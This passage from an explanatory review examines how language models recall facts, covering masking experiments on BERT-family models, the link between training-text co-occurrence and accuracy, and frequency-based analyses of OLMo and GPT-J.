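| Positionally close | 50 | 0.98 | Below 100 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Highly co-occurring | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random | 1 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

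In sentence B, hiding the knowledge-dependent words improves the answer, which can happen when those words had made a wrong answer more likely. The average effect of hiding them is zero, the same as for random words, although the knowledge-dependent words mattered in both sentences. An average near zero can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions. The measure is also most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. A fall from first place to second counts as 0.5, whereas a fall from 50th to below 100th counts as only 0.02.

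### Hiding the neighbours does the most damage

The sentences come from T-REx and cover 3.8 million different facts and 565 relations. The average sentence has 23 words, the object about two, and each hidden group four. The researchers tested 17 versions of four kinds of masked language model: BERT, RoBERTa, SpanBERT (which trains by restoring runs of adjacent words) and ALBERT (which uses the same parameters in every layer). The last column of the table shows the effect of hiding the knowledge-dependent words minus the effect of hiding random words.

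| Model | Close | Co-occurring | Knowledge-dependent | Random | Knowledge-dependent minus random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-base (cased) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| BERT-large (cased, trained on whole words) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| ALBERT-base, version 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
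| ALBERT-xlarge, version 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.35 | −0.02 |

Close words had the largest effect in every model except one version of ALBERT, where they tied with co-occurring words. Knowledge-dependent words always had a smaller effect than co-occurring words. Across all 17 models, the effect ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 for close words, 0.16 to 0.46 for co-occurring words, 0.14 to 0.41 for knowledge-dependent words and 0.09 to 0.40 for random words.

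Accuracy followed the same pattern. BERT-base put the correct answer first in 36.2% of sentences when the researchers hid only the object. This fell to 26.7% when they also hid the random words, compared with 22.1% for the knowledge-dependent words, 19.7% for the co-occurring words and 2.7% for the close words. Across the models, hiding close words lowered accuracy by 28 to 39 percentage points, co-occurring words by 16 to 35, knowledge-dependent words by 12 to 31 and random words by 8 to 30.

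Hiding any four words leaves the model with less to go on, so we subtract the effect of hiding four random words. Across the nine BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT models, the remaining effect is 0.25 to 0.35 for close words, 0.07 to 0.12 for co-occurring words, and 0.02 to 0.06 for knowledge-dependent words. So in these long sentences, hiding the words that state the fact did only slightly more damage than hiding random words. With millions of sentences, the gap between the co-occurring and knowledge-dependent groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at 0.02 in BERT-base.

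Most of the ALBERT models are a poor basis for any ranking. Version 2 of ALBERT-base lost 29.1 points, falling to 3.6% accuracy, whether the researchers masked the knowledge-dependent words or random ones. Version 1 lost only 10.9 points from random masking. This large difference suggests that some of these models perform badly with extra masks, whichever words the masks replace.

The random group is also a rough control. If its words were drawn from all the remaining words, each had about a 19% chance of selection, so the group sometimes included the subject or a neighbour of the gap. Subtracting its effect would then remove a little of the other groups' real effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It removes the information that relation words pass to the subject inside the network, and compares this with removing information from random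 words that never include the subject or the relation. Some of its random controls also match the size of the disruption.

### Grammar, names and unfamiliar input

Neighbouring words can matter for reasons unrelated to the fact. "Died" and "was" help show that a date belongs between them. If the object is "Oxford" in "University of Oxford", the neighbours are part of a name. The reciprocal rank doesn't show which words outrank the correct answer, so it cannot distinguish a model that now ranks another date first from one that no longer predicts a date at all. Ranking only candidates of the right type, as the *BEAR* test does, would show how much of the drop in score concerns the fact itself. Without that, the result is good evidence that models need nearby words to fill gaps in running text, but weaker evidence that they use those words to choose between two possible dates.

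The result is also hard to apply to short prompts. In "Columbus died on ___", the words closest to the gap are the ones that express the relation, so relying on close words is the same as prompt bias.

Hiding words may also lower a model's accuracy by making the input unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that removing words can create inputs unlike any the model saw in training. The model's response then partly reflects accidents such as its random starting parameters, rather than what it learned about the words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to classify text, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On one dataset, replacing the tokens'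 vectors with zeros reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did. Including inputs with missing words in the training raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 23 points. In those cases, at least, much of the original loss in accuracy seems to have come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing information.

This supports Li and colleagues' choice of the mask token, especially since BERT was trained to fill in masks. But its training selected about 15% of tokens for prediction, whereas the experiment hides about a quarter of the words in an average sentence (four from the group and two from the object). Masking the close words along with the object also leaves an unbroken run of about six missing words, which random masking rarely produces. SpanBERT was trained on such runs, and close words had a smaller effect on it than on any BERT or RoBERTa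 model. The effect was still 0.37, however, so unfamiliar input is probably not the main reason neighbouring words matter so much.

Extra masks can lower a model's accuracy even when they hide no words. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) added masks after the answer mask in prompts for two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in many masks over several steps. LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as the number of masks grew, and Dream's fell by 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. The tasks were exercises such as picking out the adjective from three words, so the size of the effect may be quite different for factual sentences and for older models such as BERT.

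### Shared words and spare clues

The overlap between the groups is a more serious problem for comparing knowledge-dependent words with co-occurring words. In the Columbus sentence, both groups contain "Columbus", so comparing them amounts to comparing "died" with "explorer". Across the whole dataset, these two groups overlap by 44%, as mentioned earlier, while the close words overlap with either group by only 19–21%, about what chance would produce.

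Li and colleagues reply that the overlap does not impair their estimates, because each effect is an average over a large set of samples and these sets are quite different. The knowledge-dependent and co-occurring groups are identical in only 3.1% of sentences, so the two averages do measure different things, but averaging cannot separate the contributions of words that belong to both groups. If hiding "Columbus" makes the correct date less likely, that change counts towards both effects. A cleaner test would compare the effect of hiding subject and relation words that are weakly associated with the answer to the effect of hiding strongly associated words that play no part in stating the fact.

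Masking also underestimates how much a model relies on a clue when other clues can replace it. A model that has stored when Columbus died might still identify him from "Italian explorer" and the year 1451 when his name is masked. Masking the name would then have little effect, even if the model normally used it. A small effect shows that the model didn't need the masked words in that sentence, but it may still use them when they are present.

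### Which kind of dependence goes with correct answers

Short prompts can avoid the problem of substitutes because they contain little except the subject and the relation. In their second analysis, Li and colleagues related the effects measured in Wikipedia sentences to performance on short prompts about the same facts. They wrote 7.6 million prompts for 654,112 facts, using the 328 phrases from ParaRel. They scored each fact by averaging the reciprocal rank over the different wordings and multiplying it by the model's consistency across those wordings. They included only sentences in which the model had ranked the missing words first.

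The table gives the correlation between the effect of each group and the scores on short prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Each cell shows the lowest and highest values among the 17 models.

| Effect of hiding | Combined score | Accuracy (average reciprocal rank) | Consistency |
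|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knowledge-dependent words | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Co-occurring words | 0.00 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Close words | −0.22 to −0.04 | −0.19 to −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.00 |
| Random words | −0.10 to 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Models therefore tended to do better on short prompts about a fact if they had depended on the subject and relation in the longer sentence, and worse if they had depended on words close to the blank. Li and colleagues conclude that models capture facts "ineffectively" because they depend most on the least helpful words.

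These relationships are consistent in direction but weak. Even at the highest combined correlation, 0.30, dependence on the knowledge-dependent words accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the score. In BERT-base the correlation is 0.15, which corresponds to about 2%. The paper's plots make the trends look stronger because each point is an average over many facts.

In one example, SpanBERT-large was given a sentence that contains "Kimwenza is a community in the Democratic Republic of the Congo" and, later, "the south of the capital, ___". Hiding the knowledge-dependent words lowered the reciprocal rank of "Kinshasa" by 0.86, about the same as a drop from first place to seventh. Hiding the nearby words or the co-occurring words had no effect. The model also ranked "Kinshasa" first for all three short prompts, such as "The capital of Congo is ___".

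The second sentence describes Drayton, a hamlet in England, as being in "the parish and union of Daventry" and near "the town of Daventry". Hiding the knowledge-dependent words had no effect, whereas hiding the close words lowered the reciprocal rank by 0.95 and hiding the co-occurring words lowered it by 0.85. The model scored zero on short prompts such as "Drayton is located in ___". (Li and colleagues' commentary gives the missing word as "England", but the prompts ask for Daventry.)

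The Drayton example is weaker evidence than it seems. The sentence names Daventry twice, so unless the researchers hid both mentions, the model could have copied the answer from the visible one. England also has several places called Drayton, and the short prompt doesn't specify which one, so the model's failure on that prompt may have little to do with its use of nearby words in the longer sentence.

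The correlations could also arise in several ways without one kind of dependence causing better answers. One is that some subjects are more famous than others. A model's training data probably gives the capital of Congo many times and the location of Drayton only a few. If the model has stored only the first fact, hiding "Congo" can make its answer worse but hiding "Drayton" cannot, because the model couldn't use that name to find the answer. The short prompts will show the same difference. Dependence on the subject would then be a sign that the model has stored the fact, rather than the reason it answers correctly.

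The choice of sentences could produce part of the negative correlation for close words. Suppose a model can fill a gap either by recalling the fact or by using the neighbouring words. If it gets a sentence right without help from those words, it must have recalled the fact. So in a sample of sentences the model gets right, dependence on neighbouring words will correlate with worse recall, even if the two are unrelated in Wikipedia as a whole.

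Li and colleagues also find that models restore the missing words of Wikipedia sentences more accurately when they depend more on close words. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning the models learned patterns that work on their training sentences but not on new prompts. However, part of this relationship is arithmetic, because hiding words cannot lower a reciprocal rank by more than its starting value. Sentences that the model gets wrong before any words are hidden can therefore show only small effects.

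A later training experiment by mostly the same researchers comes closer to a causal test. In *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-base further on Wikipedia, using different rules for which words to hide. Under their "deterministic" rule, they hid an object only if the subject and relation in the text allowed exactly one answer. They then tested the models on ParaRel.

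| Words hidden in the further training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|
| No further training | 39.5% | 52.1% |
| Random tokens | 43.4% | 58.8% |
| Subjects or objects | 43.9% | 60.5% |
| Any object | 44.4% | 63.7% |
| Only objects with one possible answer | 45.3% | 64.7% |

Accuracy on facts absent from the extra training text was also higher after training with the deterministic rule (38.6%) than after training with random tokens hidden (35.5%). This is some evidence that practising the step from subject and relation to object improves recall. But most of the gain in consistency over hiding random tokens came from hiding objects in general, and requiring a single answer added only about one point to each score. These scores also don't measure whether the trained model depended more on the subject and relation than before.

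### Evidence from newer models

The original experiment cannot be repeated unchanged on autoregressive models, because they normally have no mask token and cannot use the words after a gap. No later study appears to have made the same four-group comparison on them, so we don't know whether the ordering holds. Newer work covers parts of the question.

Autoregressive models rely heavily on recent text. In *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough for a confident and correct prediction in about 80–90% of the passages tested. These were ordinary passages rather than factual prompts, so the reliance on nearby text is not specific to facts. A 23-word Wikipedia sentence would usually fit within 32 tokens, so we can't infer from this result which words within a sentence matter most.

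Piskorz and colleagues also moved a block of ten useful examples among 40 irrelevant ones. The block's position affected the performance of both the autoregressive models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and the masked diffusion models, which can use text on both sides of a gap. The diffusion models did best when the useful examples were near the masked answer, wherever it was in the prompt. The advantage of nearby text is therefore not limited to models that process text from left to right.

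In short factual prompts, the subject strongly influences the answer. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four autoregressive models by patching, which means copying internal activations from one prompt into another. In the early layers, patching the token that names the entity, such as "France", controlled the answer 90–100% of the time. Patching differs from hiding a word, so this figure isn't comparable with Li and colleagues' effects. But the result makes it unlikely that a small effect of the subject in long sentences carries over to prompts that contain little besides the subject.

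*Attention Satisfies* (2023) reports a pattern similar to the one in Li and colleagues' second analysis. Large language models attended more to the words that constrained the answer, such as a basketball player's name, when they answered correctly than when they made a mistake. This is again a correlation, and fame could explain it in the same way. For questions with several correct answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds that the subject and the answers already given both affect the model's next answer. Nearby words may therefore matter because they indicate which answers the model should avoid repeating.

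The relation may be harder to tie to particular words. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify the relation in a sentence, then traced the probe's decision back to the input tokens. The tokens that contributed most were only weakly related to the words most typical of the relation, with an average correlation of about 0.1. This result concerns the probe rather than the model's own answers, but it suggests that hiding a phrase such as "born in" may leave other clues to the relation.

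Other studies look for words that a model ignores. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a common association can outweigh the part of a prompt that should change the answer. To find these cases, the researchers remove one token at a time. If the probability of the answer barely changes, the model was probably ignoring that token. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines the problem using two sets of facts that share some words, where the model gives the answer from the more common set. Both papers are consistent with the idea that models can miss the words that determine a fact, but they study errors, so they cannot show how often this happens when the answer is correct.

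The closest counterpart to the masking experiment is in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025). In one example, a model must name a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and whose name begins with "El". It answers Elton John, who was not born in New York and wrote songs for the film. The researchers object to judging the importance of words within a single prompt, because the same words may lead to a different answer in another prompt. They also avoid refilling masked words with BERT, which tends to supply the same few words each time.

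One method starts with 512 variants of each prompt, made by replacing random tokens with similar ones. It then searches for the combination of tokens, adjacent or not, that most increases the chance of the model's false answer, using a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI) that applies to combinations. To test a combination half as long as the original prompt, the method keeps it, replaces everything else and checks whether the false answer returns. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it returned 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the combinations chosen by the best of the older methods. For the smaller Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

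Masking shows which words the answer depends on in one particular sentence, whereas this test shows which words are enough to bring an answer back in a new context. The test covers only false answers and doesn't sort the words into Li and colleagues' groups, so it cannot confirm their ordering. A trigger need not be next to the answer, since *The Lion King* appears in an earlier sentence in the Elton John example. In Olmo, whose training text is public, false answers returned more reliably the more often they appeared in the same training documents as their triggers (correlation 0.72).

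## Counting the training text: how accuracy follows word frequency

Correct answers follow the training text, as Olmo's false answers do. Models tend to get a fact right more often if its subject and object appear together more often in it. Researchers have found this pattern in small and large models and in a dozen languages. The cause is much harder to establish, because frequent pairs differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency.

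### Counting shared documents

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested three sizes of GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. These autoregressive models were all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so the researchers could run counts on the training text. They took their facts from LAMA, using 20,662 for further training and 8,856 for testing.

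The counts cover only pairs of a LAMA subject and a word in the models' vocabulary, because counting every pair of phrases in the Pile would take too much computation. A document adds one to the count for Canada and Ottawa if it contains both words, however far apart they are. A long article that mentions Canada in its introduction and Ottawa in a footnote therefore counts as much as a document containing the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

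The researchers also varied the list of answers a model could choose from. The longest list was the whole vocabulary without very common words such as "the". A shorter list contained every correct answer in the dataset, and the shortest contained only the correct answers to questions about the same relation. With the shortest list, a model completing "The capital of Canada is" can choose only among capitals. Before further training, the models scored higher with shorter lists, so some of their errors must have been answers of the wrong type.

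### How much the counts alone can answer

Kang and Choi compared the models with three baselines that rank the candidates by their counts and ignore the wording of the prompt. The table shows the made-up counts for Canada from their paper, with invented totals added.

| Candidate | Documents with the candidate | Documents with the candidate and Canada | Share that mention Canada |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
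| London | 50,000 | 8 | 0.02% |
| Toronto | 10,000 | 246 | 2.5% |
| Ottawa | 500 | 19 | 3.8% |

The marginal baseline picks the most common word overall, here London. The joint baseline picks the word that shares the most documents with the subject, here Toronto. The third baseline uses pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a fixed subject, PMI ranks the words in the same order as the last column, so this baseline picks Ottawa.

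With the shortest list of candidates, the joint baseline answered about 60% of the test facts correctly, as many as GPT-J. Like the fastText result from Dufter and colleagues, this shows that association can match a model's score, so a score of 60% on this test is no evidence that a model used the relation. It doesn't show that the model works by association, either. Some of the baseline's success is trivial, since any document that mentions the Apple Watch also mentions Apple.

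### Errors that favour a more frequent word

GPT-J's mistakes are more informative because they show which wrong answers it tends to give. It gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. Similarly, it gave France (3,420 documents) instead of Belgium (87) as the country of origin of *La Promesse*.

Overall, in 38% of its errors, GPT-J favoured a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The table groups the errors by how many of the subject's documents contain the right answer. The first two columns are averages.

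| Subject's documents with the right answer | Subject's documents with GPT-J's wrong answer | Errors that favour a more frequent word |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All errors: 46% | 35% | 38% |

Kang and Choi conclude that frequent words often override the correct answer, especially when the correct answer is rare. (They label the rarest group "0", but its right answers still appear in about 1% of the subject's documents.)

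The rise from 0% to 95% is partly a result of how the measure is defined. No other word can have a higher count than the right answer if every document about the subject contains that answer, but most candidates may have higher counts if the right answer is rare. Suppose a relation has 151 possible answers and a model chooses its wrong answers at random. When the right answer has the highest count, 0% of the model's wrong answers will have a higher count. When the right answer ranks 76th, half of them will, and when it ranks last, all of them will.

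The paper gives no chance level to compare with the 38% or the 95%. The chance level is probably higher than it would be if errors were random, since models tend to give popular answers whatever the subject. A model that answered "London" to every question about birthplaces would often give a word more frequent than the right answer, through prompt bias alone. Shuffling GPT-J's wrong answers among the subjects of each relation and counting again would give one estimate of the chance level.

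The table also contains evidence that GPT-J does not simply choose the candidate that shares the most documents with the subject. If it did, the wrong answer would have the higher count in every error, but in 62% of errors the wrong answer shared no more documents with the subject than the right answer did. Counts may still influence GPT-J's choices.

### Larger models and further training

Kang and Choi also tested larger models, GPT-3.5 and two versions of ChatGPT, one of them running GPT-4, on the questions whose answers were in ChatGPT's vocabulary. These models were more accurate overall but still did worse on facts whose subject and object rarely appear together.

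OpenAI has not published these models' training text, so the researchers used counts from the Pile as a stand-in, which is reasonable for a rough comparison. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to the same quiz questions in five large text collections, including the Pile. The rank correlations between collections were 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is relatively common in one collection is usually also common in the others. The Pile counts could still be badly wrong for particular facts.

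Kang and Choi also trained the smaller models further on LAMA facts. This raised accuracy on the test facts substantially, but the models still did worse on rare facts, even those in the new training set. The models saw each training fact equally often during this stage, so differences in exposure there cannot explain the gap. Old associations may have been hard to override, or the earlier training text may have contained too little about obscure subjects for the models to learn new facts about them.

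The researchers then tried to weaken the reliance on co-occurrence by removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the training facts, starting with those whose object appears in the largest share of the subject's documents. For comparison, they removed the same number of facts at random. When tested on the original training facts, GPT-J trained on the "debiased" set did better on rare facts and worse on frequent ones than GPT-J trained on the randomly reduced set. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because the debiased set kept the rare facts while random removal discarded many of them. On the test facts, the two versions performed about equally well. So the procedure helped GPT-J learn particular rare facts but did not noticeably change how it answered questions about others.

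### Facts in the long tail

Kandpal and colleagues studied larger models, using ordinary quiz questions rather than cloze prompts. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To count people with the same name separately, they used entity-linking software, which tries to identify the person or place each name refers to.

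BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The same trend appeared in the GPT-Neo family and on another set of questions.

The researchers read one document counted as "relevant" for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% contained none. The counts therefore include documents that state the fact and documents that only mention the same two names.

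They also considered whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas models answering from memory did worst on them. GPT-Neo models also did better on rare facts when given the right paragraph. This makes it unlikely that the rare questions were badly worded or unusually confusing. But an answer that is easy to find in a paragraph may still be hard to guess without one, for instance because it is an unusual name.

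Accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the text in front of them. The estimate assumes that only size changes, but newer models have benefited from many other changes too. Frequency probably still matters to newer models, since those that Calderon and colleagues tested often failed to recall facts from rarely visited pages even when they had encoded those facts.

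### Counts across languages and training stages

Testing only a finished model doesn't show when a correlation arose. OLMo's developers released its training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* to follow 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

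The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the model's probability of recalling it was 0.95 at about 125 billion training tokens and 0.93 at about 1.7 trillion. Accuracy in English was around 80% after about 209 billion tokens and improved little after that. The researchers conclude that frequency largely explains which facts the model recalls.

Frequency explains much less about the recall of individual facts than the 0.93 correlation suggests, because each probability of recall is an average over a group of facts and hides the differences within it. The correlation also pools all 12 languages. OLMo trained mostly on English, so English facts have high counts and the model answers better in English. The language of the question could therefore produce some of the correlation, although the trend also appears within single languages.

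Liu and colleagues tested how well a fact's count predicts whether the model will recall it. For each language, they predicted recall when the count was above a threshold, and they chose the threshold that worked best on the same facts. The table compares this rule with always guessing the more common outcome, using their results after they removed facts whose names were identical in several languages.

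| Language | Threshold (shared documents) | Accuracy of the frequency rule | Accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| French | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Chinese | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The rule helped most in Spanish, where it added about five percentage points. In ten of the 12 languages, it added about one point or less. Its accuracy in English and Arabic looks high mainly because the model recalled most of the English facts and few of the Arabic ones.

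The rule also missed many correct answers. In Arabic, the model recalled 210 facts, and 209 of them had counts below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mostly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. In support, they found that the model's representations of a question and its English translation were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. But these successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, so some may have been lucky guesses.

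### Frequency and the model's internal representations

Some researchers have looked for traces of frequency inside the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when a model represents a relation in a simple way. They take the vector **s** that represents the subject in a middle layer and the vector **o** from which the model produces its answer, and look for one approximation that works for the whole relation:

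**o** ≈ W**s** + **b**

The matrix W and the vector **b** are the same for every subject. For the relation between musicians and instruments, for example, they should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. The researchers estimate W and **b** from eight examples. They then use these estimates to edit the representation of Miles Davis, aiming to make the model answer "guitar", and record how often such edits succeed.

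In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the success rate of a relation's edits correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects appeared together. The correlation was weaker for counts of subjects or objects alone. Success rates were consistently above 90% for relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average for this model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. In the OLMo models, how early in training a relation reached the threshold made little difference.

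Models therefore tend to have an orderly internal mapping for frequent pairs, which is more than one would expect if frequency strengthened only loose associations. But they can also answer well without such a mapping. After seeing five examples, OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though the edits worked for only 44% of them and a star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

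Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link with co-occurrence in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and measured how often the linear approximation gave the model's own answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. The result doesn't directly contradict that of Merullo and colleagues, because the measures and relations differ and the 0.11 gap between the two correlations could easily be chance with only 28 relations.

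Rohweder and colleagues also estimated what the model was likely to output about each subject after the neutral phrase "is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. The rank of the model's answer in this estimate predicted the success of the linear approximation better than any of the counts did, with a correlation of 0.74. A successful linear approximation may therefore partly reflect how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer, whatever the relation, which makes it weaker evidence of fact recall than it first seems.

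### What else changes with frequency

Fame is the most obvious confounder. A model learns more about famous people, so the number of shared documents could predict accuracy even if the model learned nothing from those particular documents.

Kandpal and colleagues offer some evidence that fame does not fully explain accuracy. Accuracy correlates with the number of documents that mention the subject and with the number that mention the answer. But both correlations disappear among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents. If fame alone made facts easier, both correlations should remain. However, accuracy on these questions is low, which leaves less room for a correlation to appear.

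Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, reach a similar result with better counts. They marked which person, place or thing each mention in Wikipedia refers to, then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. Their counts include indirect mentions such as "the team" and distinguish the city of Buffalo from its football team. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of fame. Page views only roughly measure how famous something is in the training text, so this comparison doesn't fully rule out fame as an explanation.

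Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked about the same fact using different names for its subject. Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, correctly answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. They then related accuracy on individual questions to how often the training text mentioned the person under any name and how often it used that particular name.

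Across ten models with public training text, the number of times the text mentions a person and the number of times it uses a particular name for them each predicted accuracy only weakly after controlling for the other. For alternative names, the partial correlations were 0.07 to 0.15 for mentions of the person and 0.03 to 0.11 for uses of the name. For the names that Wikipedia uses as article titles, the partial correlation for uses of the name was close to zero or slightly negative. So a model's access to a fact depends a little on how familiar the name is, beyond how well known the person is. These counts cover only the subject, so they don't measure what co-occurrence with the answer adds.

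Frequent facts also appear in more varied wording. A thousand copies of one sentence count the same as a thousand different statements of the fact, but the varied statements probably prepare a model better for a new prompt. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts in more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly were more likely to have both names written out rather than replaced by pronouns or descriptions. They also found that a model can learn a fact between two checkpoints after seeing it ten times or fewer, and forget one that it has just seen more than 1,000 times.

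Some frequent facts are easier to answer for reasons other than storage. A well-known answer such as London appears alongside many people in many documents, and it is also a good guess when the model has not stored the fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) finds that nanochat, a small model with public training text, is more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Accuracy also tends to rise with answer frequency when the model is given outside text, so part of the benefit may come from familiarity with the answer word. Kandpal and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they gave GPT-Neo the right paragraph, but they counted documents containing both the subject and the answer.

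Obscure subjects often have names that suggest something else. When Rohweder and colleagues looked at what OLMo 3 associates with Rolf Thommessen, whom their dataset lists as an actor, the top result was the beginning of a word like "whistleblower". They suspect that the model was representing a law firm called Thommessen, which is known for its work on whistleblowing. The model might therefore answer a question about the actor incorrectly because it confuses him with the firm, rather than because the training text contained too few statements of the fact.

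### The same curve without any heuristic

Even if researchers could remove all of these confounders, a link between frequency and accuracy would not show that a model uses co-occurrence as a shortcut. Imagine a model that answers correctly only if it has stored the fact. Suppose that one in three documents that mention the subject and object states the fact, close to what Kandpal and colleagues found, and that each statement gives the model a 1% chance of storing it. After n such documents, the probability that the model knows the fact is:

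P(known) = 1 − (1 − 0.01/3)ⁿ

This is about 3% after 10 documents, 28% after 100 and 96% after 1,000. Accuracy follows the counts closely, even though the model never answers from association. If it guesses a well-known place whenever it lacks the fact, many of its wrong answers will also be more frequent words than the correct ones, as GPT-J's were.

More realistic accounts of fact recall make the same prediction. *Predictable Confabulations* suggests that a stored fact is like a signal that has to stand out from noise. In this account, the signal grows stronger with frequency, and larger models have less noise. Topic frequency and model size account for 74–94% of the variation in recall within individual model families. This closely fits a theory in which the model stores facts and sometimes fails to retrieve them.

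The two explanations differ on which feature of the counts should affect accuracy. If a model picks the word that appears most often with the subject, only the ranking matters, so Ottawa just has to appear with Canada more often than Toronto does. If the model has to store the fact, it matters how many times the fact is stated, even when Ottawa already ranks first. Kang and Choi find that accuracy rises both with the right answer's rank and with the share of the subject's documents that contain it. But they plot the two separately, and an answer that appears in more of the subject's documents will usually also rank higher.

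Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement before the prompt, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model was more likely to repeat the false answer when that answer rarely appeared with the subject in the training text, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply favoured words that often appear with the subject. The comparison is again observational, and the model may be less likely to repeat a word that often appears with the subject because it already connects the two in another way.

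Separating these explanations requires either adjusting the counts for confounders, as Elazar and colleagues attempt, or changing the training text. Kandpal and colleagues changed the text on a small scale. They deleted relevant documents and retrained a model, and accuracy fell most on the facts that had been frequent. This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the deleted documents contained both statements of the fact and the other co-occurrences, so the drop fits either explanation.

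## Estimating the effect of training statistics without retraining

Adjusting the counts for confounders takes far less compute than training a new model, because it needs only the training text and an existing model's answers. In 2022, Elazar and colleagues used this approach to estimate how three features of the training text affect the answers of 32 masked language models. All three had some effect, and subject-object co-occurrence had the largest in every kind of model except RoBERTa. The study shows that most of these models choose the subject's most frequent co-occurring object much more often than the second most frequent. It is weaker evidence that they do so instead of recalling facts, because the two are hard to distinguish with the comparison it uses.

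### Three shortcuts

The study tests three hypotheses about how a model might answer, each describing a shortcut that ignores part of the prompt's meaning. A "pattern" here is a phrase with gaps for the subject and object, such as "X was born in Y".

| Hypothesis | What the model would ignore | Treated case | Control case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the model completes a sentence it has memorised | The meaning of the sentence, so a paraphrase may fail | The full sentence appears in the training text | The same fact in a wording that does not appear there |
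| Pattern-object co-occurrence: the model picks the object most often seen with the pattern | The subject | The pattern's most frequent object | Its next most frequent object, with the same subject and pattern |
| Subject-object co-occurrence: the model picks the object most often seen with the subject | The pattern, and so the relation | The subject's most frequent object | Its next most frequent object, with the same subject and pattern |

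A case is one combination of subject, object, relation and pattern. Its outcome is 1 if the model answers with that object and 0 otherwise.

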